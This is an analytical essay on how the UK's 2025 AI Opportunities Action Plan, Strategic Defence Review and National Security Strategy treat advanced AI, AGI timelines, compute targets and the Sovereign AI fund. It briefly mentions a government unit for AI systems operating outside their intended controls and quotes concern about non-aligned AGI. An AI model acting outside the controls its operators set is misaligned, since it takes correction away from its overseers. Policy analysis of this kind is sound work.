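# Advanced AI in the UK's 2025 opportunities plan, defence review and security strategy

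## The three documents, their authors and their official standing

In the first half of 2025 the UK government published three documents that bear on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) would become and how soon. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (the Action Plan), published on 13 January, is about economic growth. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (the Defence Review), published on 2 June, is about the armed forces. The *National Security Strategy 2025* (the Security Strategy), published on 24 June, covers security and international policy as a whole. In February the government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, to the AI Security Institute.

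Of the three documents, only the Security Strategy can be quoted straightforwardly as what the government expects of AI. A technology entrepreneur wrote the Action Plan and three outside reviewers wrote the Defence Review, and ministers then adopted parts of each.

### Commissions and authors

Both outside reviews began in July 2024, the month Labour came to power. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned the Action Plan from Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk research. Under the UK Government's terms of reference for the plan (2024), Clifford was to write a roadmap for capturing AI's benefits for growth and productivity. It was to cover how to build a competitive AI sector, spread the technology through the economy and use it in public services. His task did not include estimating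 how capable AI would become or assessing its gravest dangers. Clifford reported to Kyle, and officials in Kyle's department helped him prepare the text and deal with any conflicts of interest. The plan makes 50 recommendations in under 10,000 words. Several of its targets are for 2030, though Clifford also asked for a ten-year investment commitment.

Keir Starmer, as prime minister, launched the Defence Review on 16 July 2024. Under the UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2024-2025: Terms of reference* (2024), the defence secretary, John Healey, oversaw the work and three outsiders led it: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired soldier; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The Ministry of Defence supplied the secretariat. The terms refer to "Digital Age technologies" but do not mention AI by name. They also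 exclude all national security policy other than defence, which limits how fully the review could address advanced AI, because the armed forces would be only partly responsible for dealing with an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that its operators could no longer correct.

The Defence Review took eleven months and received more than 8,000 responses from some 1,700 individuals and organisations. It runs to roughly 50,000 words and makes 62 recommendations. It covers the strategic context up to 2040, but its vision for the armed forces is for 2035, because the Ministry of Defence plans its spending in ten-year cycles. Its statements about 2040 are therefore not necessarily backed by planned equipment or funding.

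Much less is public about how the Security Strategy was written. Richard Reeve, in a hostile commentary for the network Rethinking Security, pointed out that it never had public terms of reference and that work on it started only in February 2025, as Trump administration officials were distancing themselves from commitments to Europe. The strategy is about fifty pages long, and its stated purpose is to identify the main challenges facing the country in "an era of radical uncertainty", set out the principles of the government's approach and explain what the government will do.

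The security strategy also involved an outsider. According to the Hoover Institution, the Californian research centre where he is a visiting fellow, the historian John Bew led production of the strategy, having written its 2021 and 2023 predecessors as the prime minister's foreign policy adviser. The government published the strategy in its own name, rather than as a report by Bew with a minister's reply. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, described it as "the Government's strategic policy document".

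Bew said the strategy was meant as a guide "out to the end of this session of parliament". That session closed in 2026, so he probably meant the full Parliament, which can last until 2029. Either way, the Security Strategy covers the next few years, while the defence reviewers were looking a decade and more ahead.

### What ministers adopted

A government that accepts a recommendation commits to acting on it, but not to the author's reasons for it. Clifford's remarks about the pace of AI are mostly part of his reasons.

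The government responded to the plan on the day it was published, in a separate paper, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). Starmer wrote in the foreword that he was happy to endorse the plan and take the recommendations forward. In the paper's table of answers, the government agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations and partially agreed with two, on a licensed data set of British media and on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. The remaining recommendation concerned the copyright rules for text and data mining, which govern training AI on other people's work, and the government replied only that it had launched a consultation. Four days later, the law firm Clifford Chance nonetheless reported in *Unpacking the UK's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the government had endorsed all 50.

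Ministers also sometimes answered "Agree" without agreeing to exactly what Clifford had asked for. He wanted a long-term plan for AI infrastructure "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". They agreed, but promised a ten-year roadmap rather than ten years of funding. He also wanted a headhunting team on a par with those of top AI firms. Ministers agreed, and said two departments would consider how to achieve it.

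Clifford's plan and the government's response differ more on the future of the technology. Clifford wrote that if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years, AI would by 2029 be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security". The government does not repeat this in its response. It comes closest when it says that AI has advanced quickly and warns that a few companies will have outsized influence. It would therefore be wrong to write that "the government expects AI to dominate national security by 2029", because the forecast is Clifford's and depends on progress continuing at the same rate. Elsewhere in the plan, Clifford offers it as "my judgement" that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue, which is his summary of their expectations.

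Kyle wrote a foreword to the plan and laid it before Parliament in the command paper series, which ministers use for formal documents of this kind. The government then started spending money on the basis of the plan. This endorsement is decent evidence that ministers found Clifford's premise of rapid progress plausible enough to act on, but weak evidence that they had a date in mind.

The Defence Review has three sets of authors, and its parts differ in official standing. It opens with an introduction by Starmer and a foreword by Healey, which are government statements. The reviewers' own foreword and chapters follow. Healey wrote that the government was "endorsing the vision and accepting all 62 recommendations", which does not extend to the reviewers' analysis of the world and of the technology. He also said he wanted the result to be Britain's review and "not just the Government's".

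Yet the reviewers worked closely with the government. They described the review as conducted "with, and not to, the Ministry of Defence", kept the prime minister and the defence secretary informed, and thought it should contain no surprises for either. Officials very likely saw the Defence Review's statements about AI before publication. Those statements can fairly be described as views the ministry could accept, but it is fairer to attribute them to Robertson, Barrons and Hill.

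GOV.UK's labels are a poor guide to who wrote these documents and what official standing they have. The site accurately labels the Action Plan an "Independent report" and the government response a "Policy paper". But it also labels both the Defence Review and the Security Strategy a "Policy paper", even though outsiders wrote the Defence Review.

In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), official correspondence published on 10 June 2026, the government stated in its own voice and without qualification that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months. But the next sentence, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, begins "Some predict".

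### A defence review without a strategy

Governments normally settle their security strategy before deciding what armed forces it requires. Reeve notes that every earlier UK national security strategy came before the defence review or together with it. In 2025 the defence review came out three weeks before the strategy. Reeve thinks this did considerable damage, leaving the Security Strategy "ancillary" to the larger document and giving it the same military tone. *National Security Strategy: RUSI Reaction*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, takes the more favourable view that the strategy places the Defence Review in a fuller context. The Joint Committee listed sequencing among the problems with how the strategy was developed. In its reply, published in June 2026, the government said it had brought together several strategies, reviews and audits, some still in progress at the time.

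The defence review came out before the Security Strategy, so Robertson, Barrons and Hill had no current security strategy from which to take assumptions about AI. The last one dated from 2023, under a Conservative government. They did have the Action Plan, which they cite in a footnote. If ideas about AI passed between the documents, they passed from the outside authors to the government's own text.

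### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and the differences can shift forecasts of its arrival by years. The defence review defines AGI in a footnote as AI that matches or surpasses the human ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations, "unaided". The word "unaided" makes the definition stricter, since it excludes a system that needs an engineer to prepare it for each new kind of work. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does something no biologist can do, but it is far from AGI because it cannot do anything else.

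Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Software that took over most of a country's programming and clerical work would qualify even if it were hopeless at science. The distinction matters when reading official documents, because an author can expect upheaval from AI without mentioning AGI.

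Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. The model behind ChatGPT was at the frontier when OpenAI launched it in late 2022 and had fallen well behind by 2025. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Isambard-AI, the publicly funded supercomputer at Bristol, provides compute, as does a private data centre full of AI chips.

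### The 2021 baseline, and how to recognise an expectation

The UK government had addressed AGI before 2025. Boris Johnson's government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. Near the end, in the part on governance and under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", and the unforeseeable changes AGI would bring, "seriously". "Non-aligned" here means pursuing aims at odds with human ones. The strategy stated the government's own position, since two cabinet ministers signed the foreword and there was no outside author.

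That sentence comes after a cautious passage headed "The longer term". The government recalled there that since the 1950s the promises of AI researchers had always stayed "about 20 years away". It said it was concerned first with existing systems, and it expected AI to disrupt the world as the car and the computer had done, long before any system "wakes up". It also said it was critical to watch how the technology evolved and to take the possibility of AGI seriously.

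Governments seldom say directly in strategy documents whether they expect AGI. Tone is poor evidence, because a government can sound grave about something it thinks remote. Four signs are more useful for judging whether the government of 2021 expected AGI.

The plainest kind of statement is an explicit forecast that something will happen within some period. The 2021 strategy forecasts that AI "will become mainstream in much of the economy" over the coming decade, but it makes no forecast about AGI.

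In a conditional forecast, such as Clifford's sentence about 2029, the author says what they think will happen if a trend continues. Readers have to look elsewhere in the text for how likely the author thinks the trend is to continue, and often they won't find it.

Planning dates also give indirect evidence of what the writers expect. When the defence reviewers describe the forces they want by 2035, they imply something about the world those forces will operate in. But this evidence is easy to over-read. An author may leave AGI out of a plan for 2035 because she doubts it will arrive by then, or because nobody asked her to consider it.

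The last sign is whether a government assigns money or duties to a problem. This is the hardest of the four to fake because it commits staff, budgets or legal powers. However, a government can fund work on AGI because the consequences would be enormous, even if it thinks the chance is small, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Spending therefore shows that ministers took a possibility seriously, but not how likely they thought it was.

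The 2021 strategy, published four years before the Security Strategy, makes neither kind of forecast about AGI and gives no date for it, but treats it as possible and dangerous enough to monitor. The government told the Office for AI, the policy team then responsible for the subject, to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term AI safety and risks. It promised to set up horizon-scanning functions for AI safety within six months. It also promised to work with the national security agencies, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks, and to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

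## The AI Opportunities Action Plan: investing on the condition that progress continues

The Action Plan's central argument comes at the end of its opening chapter. Clifford concedes that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but judges that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue. He thinks investing and preparing too little is much riskier than doing too much. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from using existing AI and from its new infrastructure and skilled people. If progress continues, a country with a stake in advanced AI could help shape the future of science, technology and work, while a country without one would have to live with decisions made abroad. He concludes that investing is "a crucial asymmetric bet" that Britain must make.

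### The asymmetric bet

A bet is asymmetric if the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Clifford gives no figures for his bet, but a table with invented ones shows how the argument works. Each number is Britain's net benefit relative to a baseline in which it invests little and progress slows.

| | Progress stays fast | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Britain invests heavily | 10 | 2 |
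| Britain invests little | −8 | 0 |

Heavy investment leaves Britain 18 points better off than light investment if progress stays fast, and 2 points better off if progress slows. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected advantage of investing heavily is 18p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 16p, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Because heavy investment is better in both cases (decision theorists say it "dominates"), ministers do not have to decide which forecasters to believe.

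This makes the bet poor evidence of what Clifford, or the ministers who endorsed his plan, expected to happen. Someone who put the chance of fast progress at 5% could accept the argument as readily as someone who put it at 95%. The probability still affects how much to spend, since the expected advantage in this example is 2.8 points at 5% and 17.2 points at 95%.

The argument depends on investment being worthwhile even if progress is slow (the 2 in the slow column). Clifford's evidence for this is mostly about using AI, such as pilots in which AI helps teachers with the 15 or more hours a week they spend on planning and marking, and a £21 million fund that helps hospitals buy tools for reading chest scans. Britain could get most of these benefits by renting foreign models. They are good reasons to adopt AI, but much weaker reasons to build supercomputers or back frontier companies, which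 are worthwhile mainly if progress continues. The argument is therefore most convincing for the plan's proposals on public services and least convincing for those on national champions.

Building capacity can also leave stranded assets, equipment that no longer earns back its cost. If progress stalled in 2027, Britain might have bought chips for research that nobody was doing and grid connections for data centres that nobody wanted. Suppose this turned the 2 into −3. Investing would then be worthwhile only if 18p was greater than 3(1 − p), which means a probability of fast progress above one in seven. That is still a low threshold. This version, in which the investment can lose, is probably closer to what Clifford meant, because he also tells the government to be ready "to absorb some risk".

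Two features of the plan limit the public's exposure to such losses. Clifford wanted private companies to own most of the computing capacity, so their shareholders would bear most of the loss. The government is also increasing its own spending gradually. Under its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), investment in public AI computing passes £300 million a year only in 2029, which leaves time to stop.

A government that does not invest in AI can use the money, land and electricity for something else, so the bottom row of the table should also include the value of that alternative, which is the opportunity cost of investing. If the alternative was worth 4 points however AI turned out, investing would be 14 points better under fast progress and 7 points worse under slow progress, counting the stranded assets. Investing would then be the better choice only if the probability of fast progress exceeded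 one in three. A minister could reasonably have doubted that in January 2025, so forecasts would matter after all. The public money involved is small compared with total state spending, but electricity is harder to spare. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a set of expectations for data centre developers published that October, has "Lower electricity bills" as its first heading.

The 10 may be the weakest number in the table, because it is right only if Britain is sure to get its stake when it invests and progress is fast. If the chance of that is only one in five, and Britain otherwise ends up as badly placed as if it had not tried, the average result of investing under fast progress falls from 10 to −4.4. With the other two corrections, investing is then slightly worse than the alternative even if progress is fast, and much worse if it slows. These numbers are invented, and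 a more optimistic reader could choose others. But with them, the plan seems to depend at least as much on whether a medium-sized country can buy a meaningful stake as on how fast AI advances, and Clifford says much less about the first question.

Harm from AI itself is harder to include. Some harms would come with fast progress whatever Britain did. These lower both cells in the fast column equally, so only the harm that British investment adds or prevents affects the choice. If investing added 20 points of harm under fast progress in the original table, perhaps by intensifying a race between developers, it would be 2 points worse than not investing if progress was fast and 2 points better if it slowed. Investing would then make sense only if fast progress was less likely than not, and the case for it would weaken the more a minister believed the forecasts.

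Clifford assumes the opposite effect, because a country at the frontier can influence the values, safety and governance of AI. Both effects are probably modest for Britain, but if it is big enough to make AI safer, it is presumably also big enough to make AI more dangerous.

The plan discusses protecting the public, and recommendation 23 asks for continued support for AISI, but its argument for betting on continued AI progress does not account for possible harm. By late 2026 the government was budgeting for such harm. *Budget 2026*, by the City AM reporter Saskia Koopman (2026), described a new £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

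### What Clifford expected by 2029

Clifford forecasts in the plan's third and last section that AI will be "a dominant factor" in the economy and national security by 2029 if progress continues at its current pace. He first observes that AI systems increasingly match or surpass people across a range of tasks but still have many limitations, and that industry is investing as though capabilities will keep growing rapidly.

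The forecast is bold but hard to test. Clifford does not say how much of Britain's growth, or of any country's military strength, AI would have to account for to be dominant. He also does not say how to measure "progress". The sentence before the forecast is about computing power, but capabilities do not necessarily rise in step with computing power, and better methods can improve a model without more of it.

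He is more definite about agents, which he defines as systems that can take an objective and then "reason, plan and act to achieve it". He expects them "very soon" and attaches no condition. This is the closest the plan comes to a plain forecast of what AI will be able to do.

Clifford describes something closer to transformative AI than to AGI. The plan never uses the terms "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence", and it does not set out a stage at which AI could do most of what people do.

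Clifford's recommendations on skills suggest that he expected people to remain central for some years. He wants Britain to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030 and thinks universities will probably remain the usual way into the profession until at least then. He is cautious about jobs in general, saying that AI will replace some, augment many and create an unknown number. Training more professionals is sensible if AI is a powerful tool that skilled people operate, but it would be a strange priority for someone who thought AI would likely be doing most of the profession's own work by 2030. However, his brief was growth and productivity, so he may simply have planned for the future he was commissioned to address.

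There is some reason to doubt the plan's biggest economic figure. Clifford writes that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030, citing a report on Google's impact in Britain by the consultancy Public First. The Treasury later used a more cautious range at the 2026 Budget, where Koopman reported that it cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Over five years, that would raise output by about 2% to 7%, or very roughly £60 billion to £200 billion a year in an economy of £3 trillion.

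### The compute figures

According to Clifford, frontier models in 2024 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as those of 2019, and he thinks a similar rate of growth, about 6.3 times a year, is likely up to 2029. In a footnote to recommendation 2, however, he assumes that computing requirements will grow by 4 times a year, which is 1,024 times over five years. He does not explain why the two rates differ, though by 2029 one gives a result about ten times the other.

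In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the UK government chose the higher figure, writing that demand for compute at the frontier "is set to increase 10,000 times by the end of the decade". In January it had been careful not to repeat Clifford's forecast about 2029, but here it made its own unconditional forecast. That forecast is about demand for computing power, though, and doesn't directly address what the resulting models will be able to do.

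In Recommendation 2, Clifford called for the capacity of the AI Research Resource to grow by at least 20 times by 2030, and the government agreed. The Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and smaller companies can use. Its main machines are Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. The roadmap set the target at 420 AI exaFLOPS, up from 21 in 2025. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.

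Growing twentyfold in five years means growing about 1.8 times a year. If frontier compute grows 4 times a year over those five years, Britain's public capacity will shrink to about a fiftieth of its 2025 size relative to the frontier. If frontier compute grows 10,000 times in that period, as the government said it would, public capacity will shrink to a five-hundredth. Even at the slower rate, frontier compute would grow twentyfold in two years and two months. Clifford writes that Britain needs to "run to stand still", but on his own assumptions the planned expansion would still leave it far behind.

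The comparison is rough because the figures for frontier models count the total calculations in training, whereas exaFLOPS measure a computer's speed. A developer can raise the total by training for longer as well as by buying more chips. The result also depends on the starting year. UK Government figures released in January 2026 show public capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 to 21 in 2025, mostly before the plan could have had any effect. Measured from 2024, the target is a 210-fold increase in six years. If frontier training compute grew fourfold each year, it would increase about 4,100-fold over the same period, and public capacity relative to it would fall to about a twentieth of its 2024 level.

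Recommendation 2 is still defensible, because Clifford wanted the state to have enough capacity to train several AI models a year, keep research up to date and maintain critical services if the market was disrupted. That does not require matching the frontier companies. He divided Britain's supply into sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic compute, which private companies own and run in Britain; and international compute, which Britain reaches through agreements with other countries. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest of these. A British rival to OpenAI will therefore not train its best model on the public supercomputers, and would have to raise the money for its computing elsewhere.

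In a second footnote, Clifford explains why a twentyfold expansion need not cost twenty times as much. If hardware keeps improving on trend, by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips will buy 8 times as much computation, and the chips will need a quarter of the power for the same computation. Twenty times the capacity would then require 2.5 times the spending on chips (£250 million instead of £2 billion, if the original capacity cost £100 million) and 5 times the electricity. The actual cost would be higher, because the government cannot wait until 2030 to buy everything and chips are only part of the cost of a supercomputer.

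The same calculation shows why frontier costs are so large. Growth of 1,024 times, divided by 8, still means spending 128 times as much. The roadmap allocates more than £1 billion to the AI Research Resource up to 2030. It notes that the largest cloud companies had committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone.

### National champions and recommendation 50

In the plan's third section, Clifford turns from growth to power. He argues that the people and countries that decide how AI systems operate, and what values they reflect, will have "huge influence over our lives", so Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. He doubts that the market alone will pay for a new challenger, particularly in the next two or three years, because the leading firms are so far ahead, and he concludes that the state has to help.

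His models are Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which he contrasts with the "invisible hand". MITI used its control over foreign currency and technology licences to build up Japanese manufacturers and shelter them from foreign competition, whereas Singapore's board attracted foreign manufacturers with sites and tax breaks. Clifford wants to combine the two approaches. He hopes for British champions, but he also wants Britain to be the best state partner for the companies building frontier AI, most of which are American.

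He never defines a national champion, and one of his examples shows why it matters. He counts DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014. DeepMind employs many researchers in London and pays them well, but whether Britain could direct its technology in a crisis is another matter. (The Security Strategy takes a view of its own on how much AI Britain needs to control.)

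The historical comparison has a further weakness. Japan and Singapore were catching up, and their officials could see from richer countries which industries were worth having. Even so, MITI misjudged some of them. In the early 1960s it tried to limit the number of Japanese carmakers, which would have kept Honda out of the business. A government at the frontier of AI has no richer country to copy, so if it makes what Clifford calls "concentrated bets", it has to guess which methods will work. He allows for this by asking for early tolerance of scientific and technical risk and by including newer fields, such as robotics and AI for science, where no company yet has a commanding lead.

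Recommendation 50, the last in the plan, is to create a new unit called UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". The unit could invest in companies, form joint ventures, create and spin out new businesses, and promise to buy products before they existed. To attract companies, it would offer sites for computing, access to valuable public data, help recruiting from abroad and close contact with the national security agencies. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI was governed.

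In its response, the UK Government agreed, with some changes. It promised a new "function" to support national champions at the frontier and listed ways it would work with companies: Growth Zones and compute, data sets, help with relocating talent, and introductions to the security community. The list closely follows Clifford's but leaves out his first item, direct investment.

Five months later, the 2025 spending review allocated more than £2 billion to implementing the plan, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This included up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which was to work with the state-owned British Business Bank. But in its first year the unit did little that resembled MITI. According to the UK Government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, the unit had allocated public compute to researchers and start-ups, put £8 million into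 OpenBind, a project creating data for drug discovery, and expanded a fellowship scheme. An investment phase was to follow in April under James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton.

### The Sovereign AI Fund at work

The government launched the unit's £500 million fund in April 2026. Ministers described it as a "decisive shift" away from traditional grants, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund to scale homegrown tech champions* (2026). The fund is small compared with private investment. The same article reports that British AI firms raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026.

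The fund's first equity investment was in the start-up Callosum, and six other companies received time on the public supercomputers. *The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Unit*, a commentary from the Westminster think tank Policy Connect, highlighted the fund's fast-track visas, with decisions within one working day, but asked whether infrastructure would expand fast enough to match progress elsewhere.

The fund answers doubts about its size by saying that money is only part of what it offers. Its website, Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*, argues that any serious investor can provide money, but only the state can add public compute, visas and other assets. In June, Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications for compute in three months. They requested over 67 million hours of chip time, equivalent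 to running about 7,600 chips continuously for a year. The fund responded by doubling the amount available to the start-ups it supports.

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, gave a different answer in January 2026. "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China," she said of data centre projects, in remarks quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Her position is realistic for a country of Britain's size, but it is less ambitious than Starmer's foreword of a year earlier, which presented the plan as a way to make Britain "an AI superpower".

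The fund made larger deals in autumn 2026. On 11 November it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) put the company's value at over £5 billion. On 23 November the fund backed Agon, which is building a "virtual battlefield" for testing military AI. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, and the state's National Security Strategic Investment Fund also took part, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Between April and November the fund also invested in Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

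The size of Britain's stake is difficult to determine. Wraight (2026) noted in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* that the state's contribution to the Agon round was undisclosed. The fund's website gives its investment range as £1 million to £10 million in one place and £1 million to £20 million in another. An investment of £20 million would buy about 6% of Agon but only 0.4% of Fractile, excluding any contribution from the British Business Bank. Clifford wanted a share of the profits and influence over governance. A holding of less than 1% would bring a small share of the profits and, unless the contract gave the state special rights, almost no influence.

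These three companies make chips, testing software and tools for chemistry. None makes general-purpose models to compete with the American leaders, which is the ambition the plan's boldest sentences suggest. Clifford allowed for this, since he wanted champions at several "critical layers" of the industry. By January 2026 the government said the unit's aim was to help firms become world leading in "critical parts of the AI value chain", which is more attainable than having a British company at the frontier of AI capabilities.

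The fund is still growing, though official accounts differ on the amount. Four days before the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £60 million for it, and Koopman gave the same figure on Budget day. The Cabinet Office's announcement about Agon said the Budget had provided an additional £140 million. Separately, the government had opened a £100 million competition for British AI companies to improve public services, described in the Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The competition uses Clifford's other main lever, the state's power as a customer.

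### Delivery of the rest of the plan

The UK Government counted 38 of the 50 commitments as met after a year. The trade body techUK strongly welcomed the government's update, but the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) graded the result "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Work on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision, was still in progress.

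A count of this kind gives publishing guidance on open data the same weight as a huge expansion of computing. It also gives credit for work that has only begun. The government had opened Isambard-AI in July 2025, earmarked up to £250 million for cloud computing and promised to expand the Cambridge supercomputer sixfold by spring 2026, but the 21 exaFLOPS in its official figures were still only 5% of the target for 2030.

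Some of the clearest results were in public services. AI was helping to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Clifford expected benefits like this even if AI progress slowed, and they don't depend on Britain having any stake in frontier AI.

Data centres were harder to deliver. By January 2026 the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where developers get help with planning and electricity. It credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, and put total AI investment pledged since January 2025 at £68 billion. But in October, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported that projects were stalling in planning just as John Healey, who had moved from defence secretary to chancellor, promised faster electricity connections. The government had already set up a delivery unit to arrange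 power and planning for the zones.

By then the department responsible for the plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer existed. Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, had broken it up in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gave AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, on the grounds that technology is the foundation of every industry and not a sector of its own. The taskforce's closeness to the prime minister could give AI policy more weight, but the change also disrupted the work. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had admitted parts of the old department had yet to be reassigned.

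## The Strategic Defence Review: general intelligence named, present-day AI planned for

The Action Plan does not mention AGI. The Defence Review, published less than five months later, mentions it twice. The more striking mention, in Box 2 of Chapter 2, describes forecasts of when AGI will occur as "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence". The Review does not specify those implications. None of its 62 recommendations mentions AGI, and the AI it recommends funding is mostly of a kind that already existed in 2025.

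### One sentence in a list of technologies

On one point the sentence is bolder than it first appears, because the reviewers write about when AGI will occur and not whether it will. Otherwise they commit themselves to very little. They give no date and no probability, and the forecasts they mention are other people's. (Those forecasts had indeed been getting shorter.)

The Review defines general intelligence in footnote 27, at the end of the web text that the UK Government published. The definition requires AI to match or surpass people but sets no upper limit on its ability. It covers both a system about as good as a competent staff officer and one far better than any human planner, so the phrase "profound implications" could refer to either. An army could probably absorb the first much as it absorbs new staff, though the system would be cheap and could work around the clock. The second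 could upset the balance of power between states.

The Ministry of Defence's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 described AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Describing AI by the tasks it does suits a department deciding what to buy. The Strategic Defence Review's footnote is instead about the ability to learn new tasks, which is harder to specify in a contract.

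Box 2 lists nine groups of technologies that are "redefining warfare". AI comes first, and the sentence about AGI follows one about better and faster decisions. The other eight are robotics, precision weapons, lasers and other directed energy weapons, hypersonic missiles, satellites, quantum technology, cyber threats and engineering biology. The chapter covers the period to 2040, so the list includes whatever might matter over fifteen years.

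The Strategic Defence Review introduces the list by saying that battlefield advantage will come from combining technologies, not from any single advance. That is sensible for lasers and missiles but fits AGI badly, because a machine that could learn and apply knowledge as well as a scientist would presumably speed up work on most of the other eight items. The Review does not discuss this, and it treats AGI as a possible further development of one technology among many.

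The Strategic Defence Review follows up some of the technologies it lists alongside AGI. It warns in the same box that engineering biology could produce new pathogens, and two chapters later it makes chemical and biological defence the "essential and urgent" work of a new defence research organisation. Space and cyber each have their own part of chapter 7, with recommendations. No recommendation names AGI, but none names quantum computing or hypersonic missiles either.

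### The AI the reviewers asked for

The largest AI-related commitment is the digital "targeting web", which is due in 2027. Healey promised more than £1 billion for it in his foreword. The web would connect sensors, which find targets, with "deciders", who choose how to respond, and "effectors", which carry out the response. In the review's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a target, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation disables it.

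The ship, the satellite and the aircraft in this example may belong to different services. The Strategic Defence Review criticises the Navy, Army and Air Force for largely developing their equipment and training separately and joining up only on the battlefield. With a shared web, a commander could see what any service had found and choose from the means available across all of them. AI would help by sifting the data and supporting quicker decisions.

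None of this requires AGI. Recognising an object in sensor data and comparing a few possible responses are narrow tasks. The difficult part is getting secure networks, common data standards and a cloud service for secret information to work together. The reviewers wanted a basic version in 2026. *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, a critical paper from Madrid's Elcano Royal Institute, says that Britain's concepts for future war look like a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", a thesis popular in the 1990s that sensors, networks and precision weapons would transform war. If this is right, the review's main digital project rests on an idea much older than the current generation of AI, although AI may finally make it practical.

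Recommendation 29 is the only one of the 62 that names AI. In it, the reviewers called for "greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" over the next five years, supported by a protected Defence AI Investment Fund and a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre. "Protected" means that the ministry could not use the fund to cover overspending on other programmes. The reviewers did not say how large the fund should be. Its purpose was to speed up adoption, starting with "the most promising use-cases", which favours products that can already be demonstrated. The centre, for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, was to begin work by February 2026.

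The Strategic Defence Review also called for the ministry to spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on "novel technologies" each year, with contracts signed within three months. It cites the chancellor's Spring Statement of March 2025 for the 10% target. The target is not specific to AI, so a laser or a new type of uncrewed boat would presumably count too.

The Strategic Defence Review recommends automating at least 20% of the ministry's human resources, finance and commercial functions by July 2028, as "a minimum first step". This would free people for other work, including about 5,000 military personnel whom the reviewers want in front-line roles. Civil Service costs are to fall by at least 10% by 2030. But the same recommendation rules out any further cut in the number of regular troops, and the reviewers expect the total to rise when money allows, even with far more autonomous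 equipment.

The Strategic Defence Review's aims of automating a fifth of paperwork and enlarging the army are only weak evidence of whether Robertson, Barrons and Hill expected AGI by the early 2030s. A planner who thought it likely might have aimed to automate more, and might at least have asked whether the army should grow. But the regular forces had shrunk by 8% since 2022 and Russia was at war in Europe, which are good reasons to want more soldiers however AI develops.

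### Looking for a consequence in 62 recommendations

At most one recommendation, number 5, follows from the AGI sentence, and only indirectly. A few paragraphs before it, in chapter 4.1, the review mentions AGI for the second time. It argues that digital systems are essential to a force dominated by AI and uncrewed equipment, and to "preparing the ground for the profound potential impact" of AGI. Recommendation 5 then tells the ministry to protect digital spending as a "no-fail priority". The review also calls for at least 10% of spending on the ministry's main digital systems to shift from current to next-generation technology each year.

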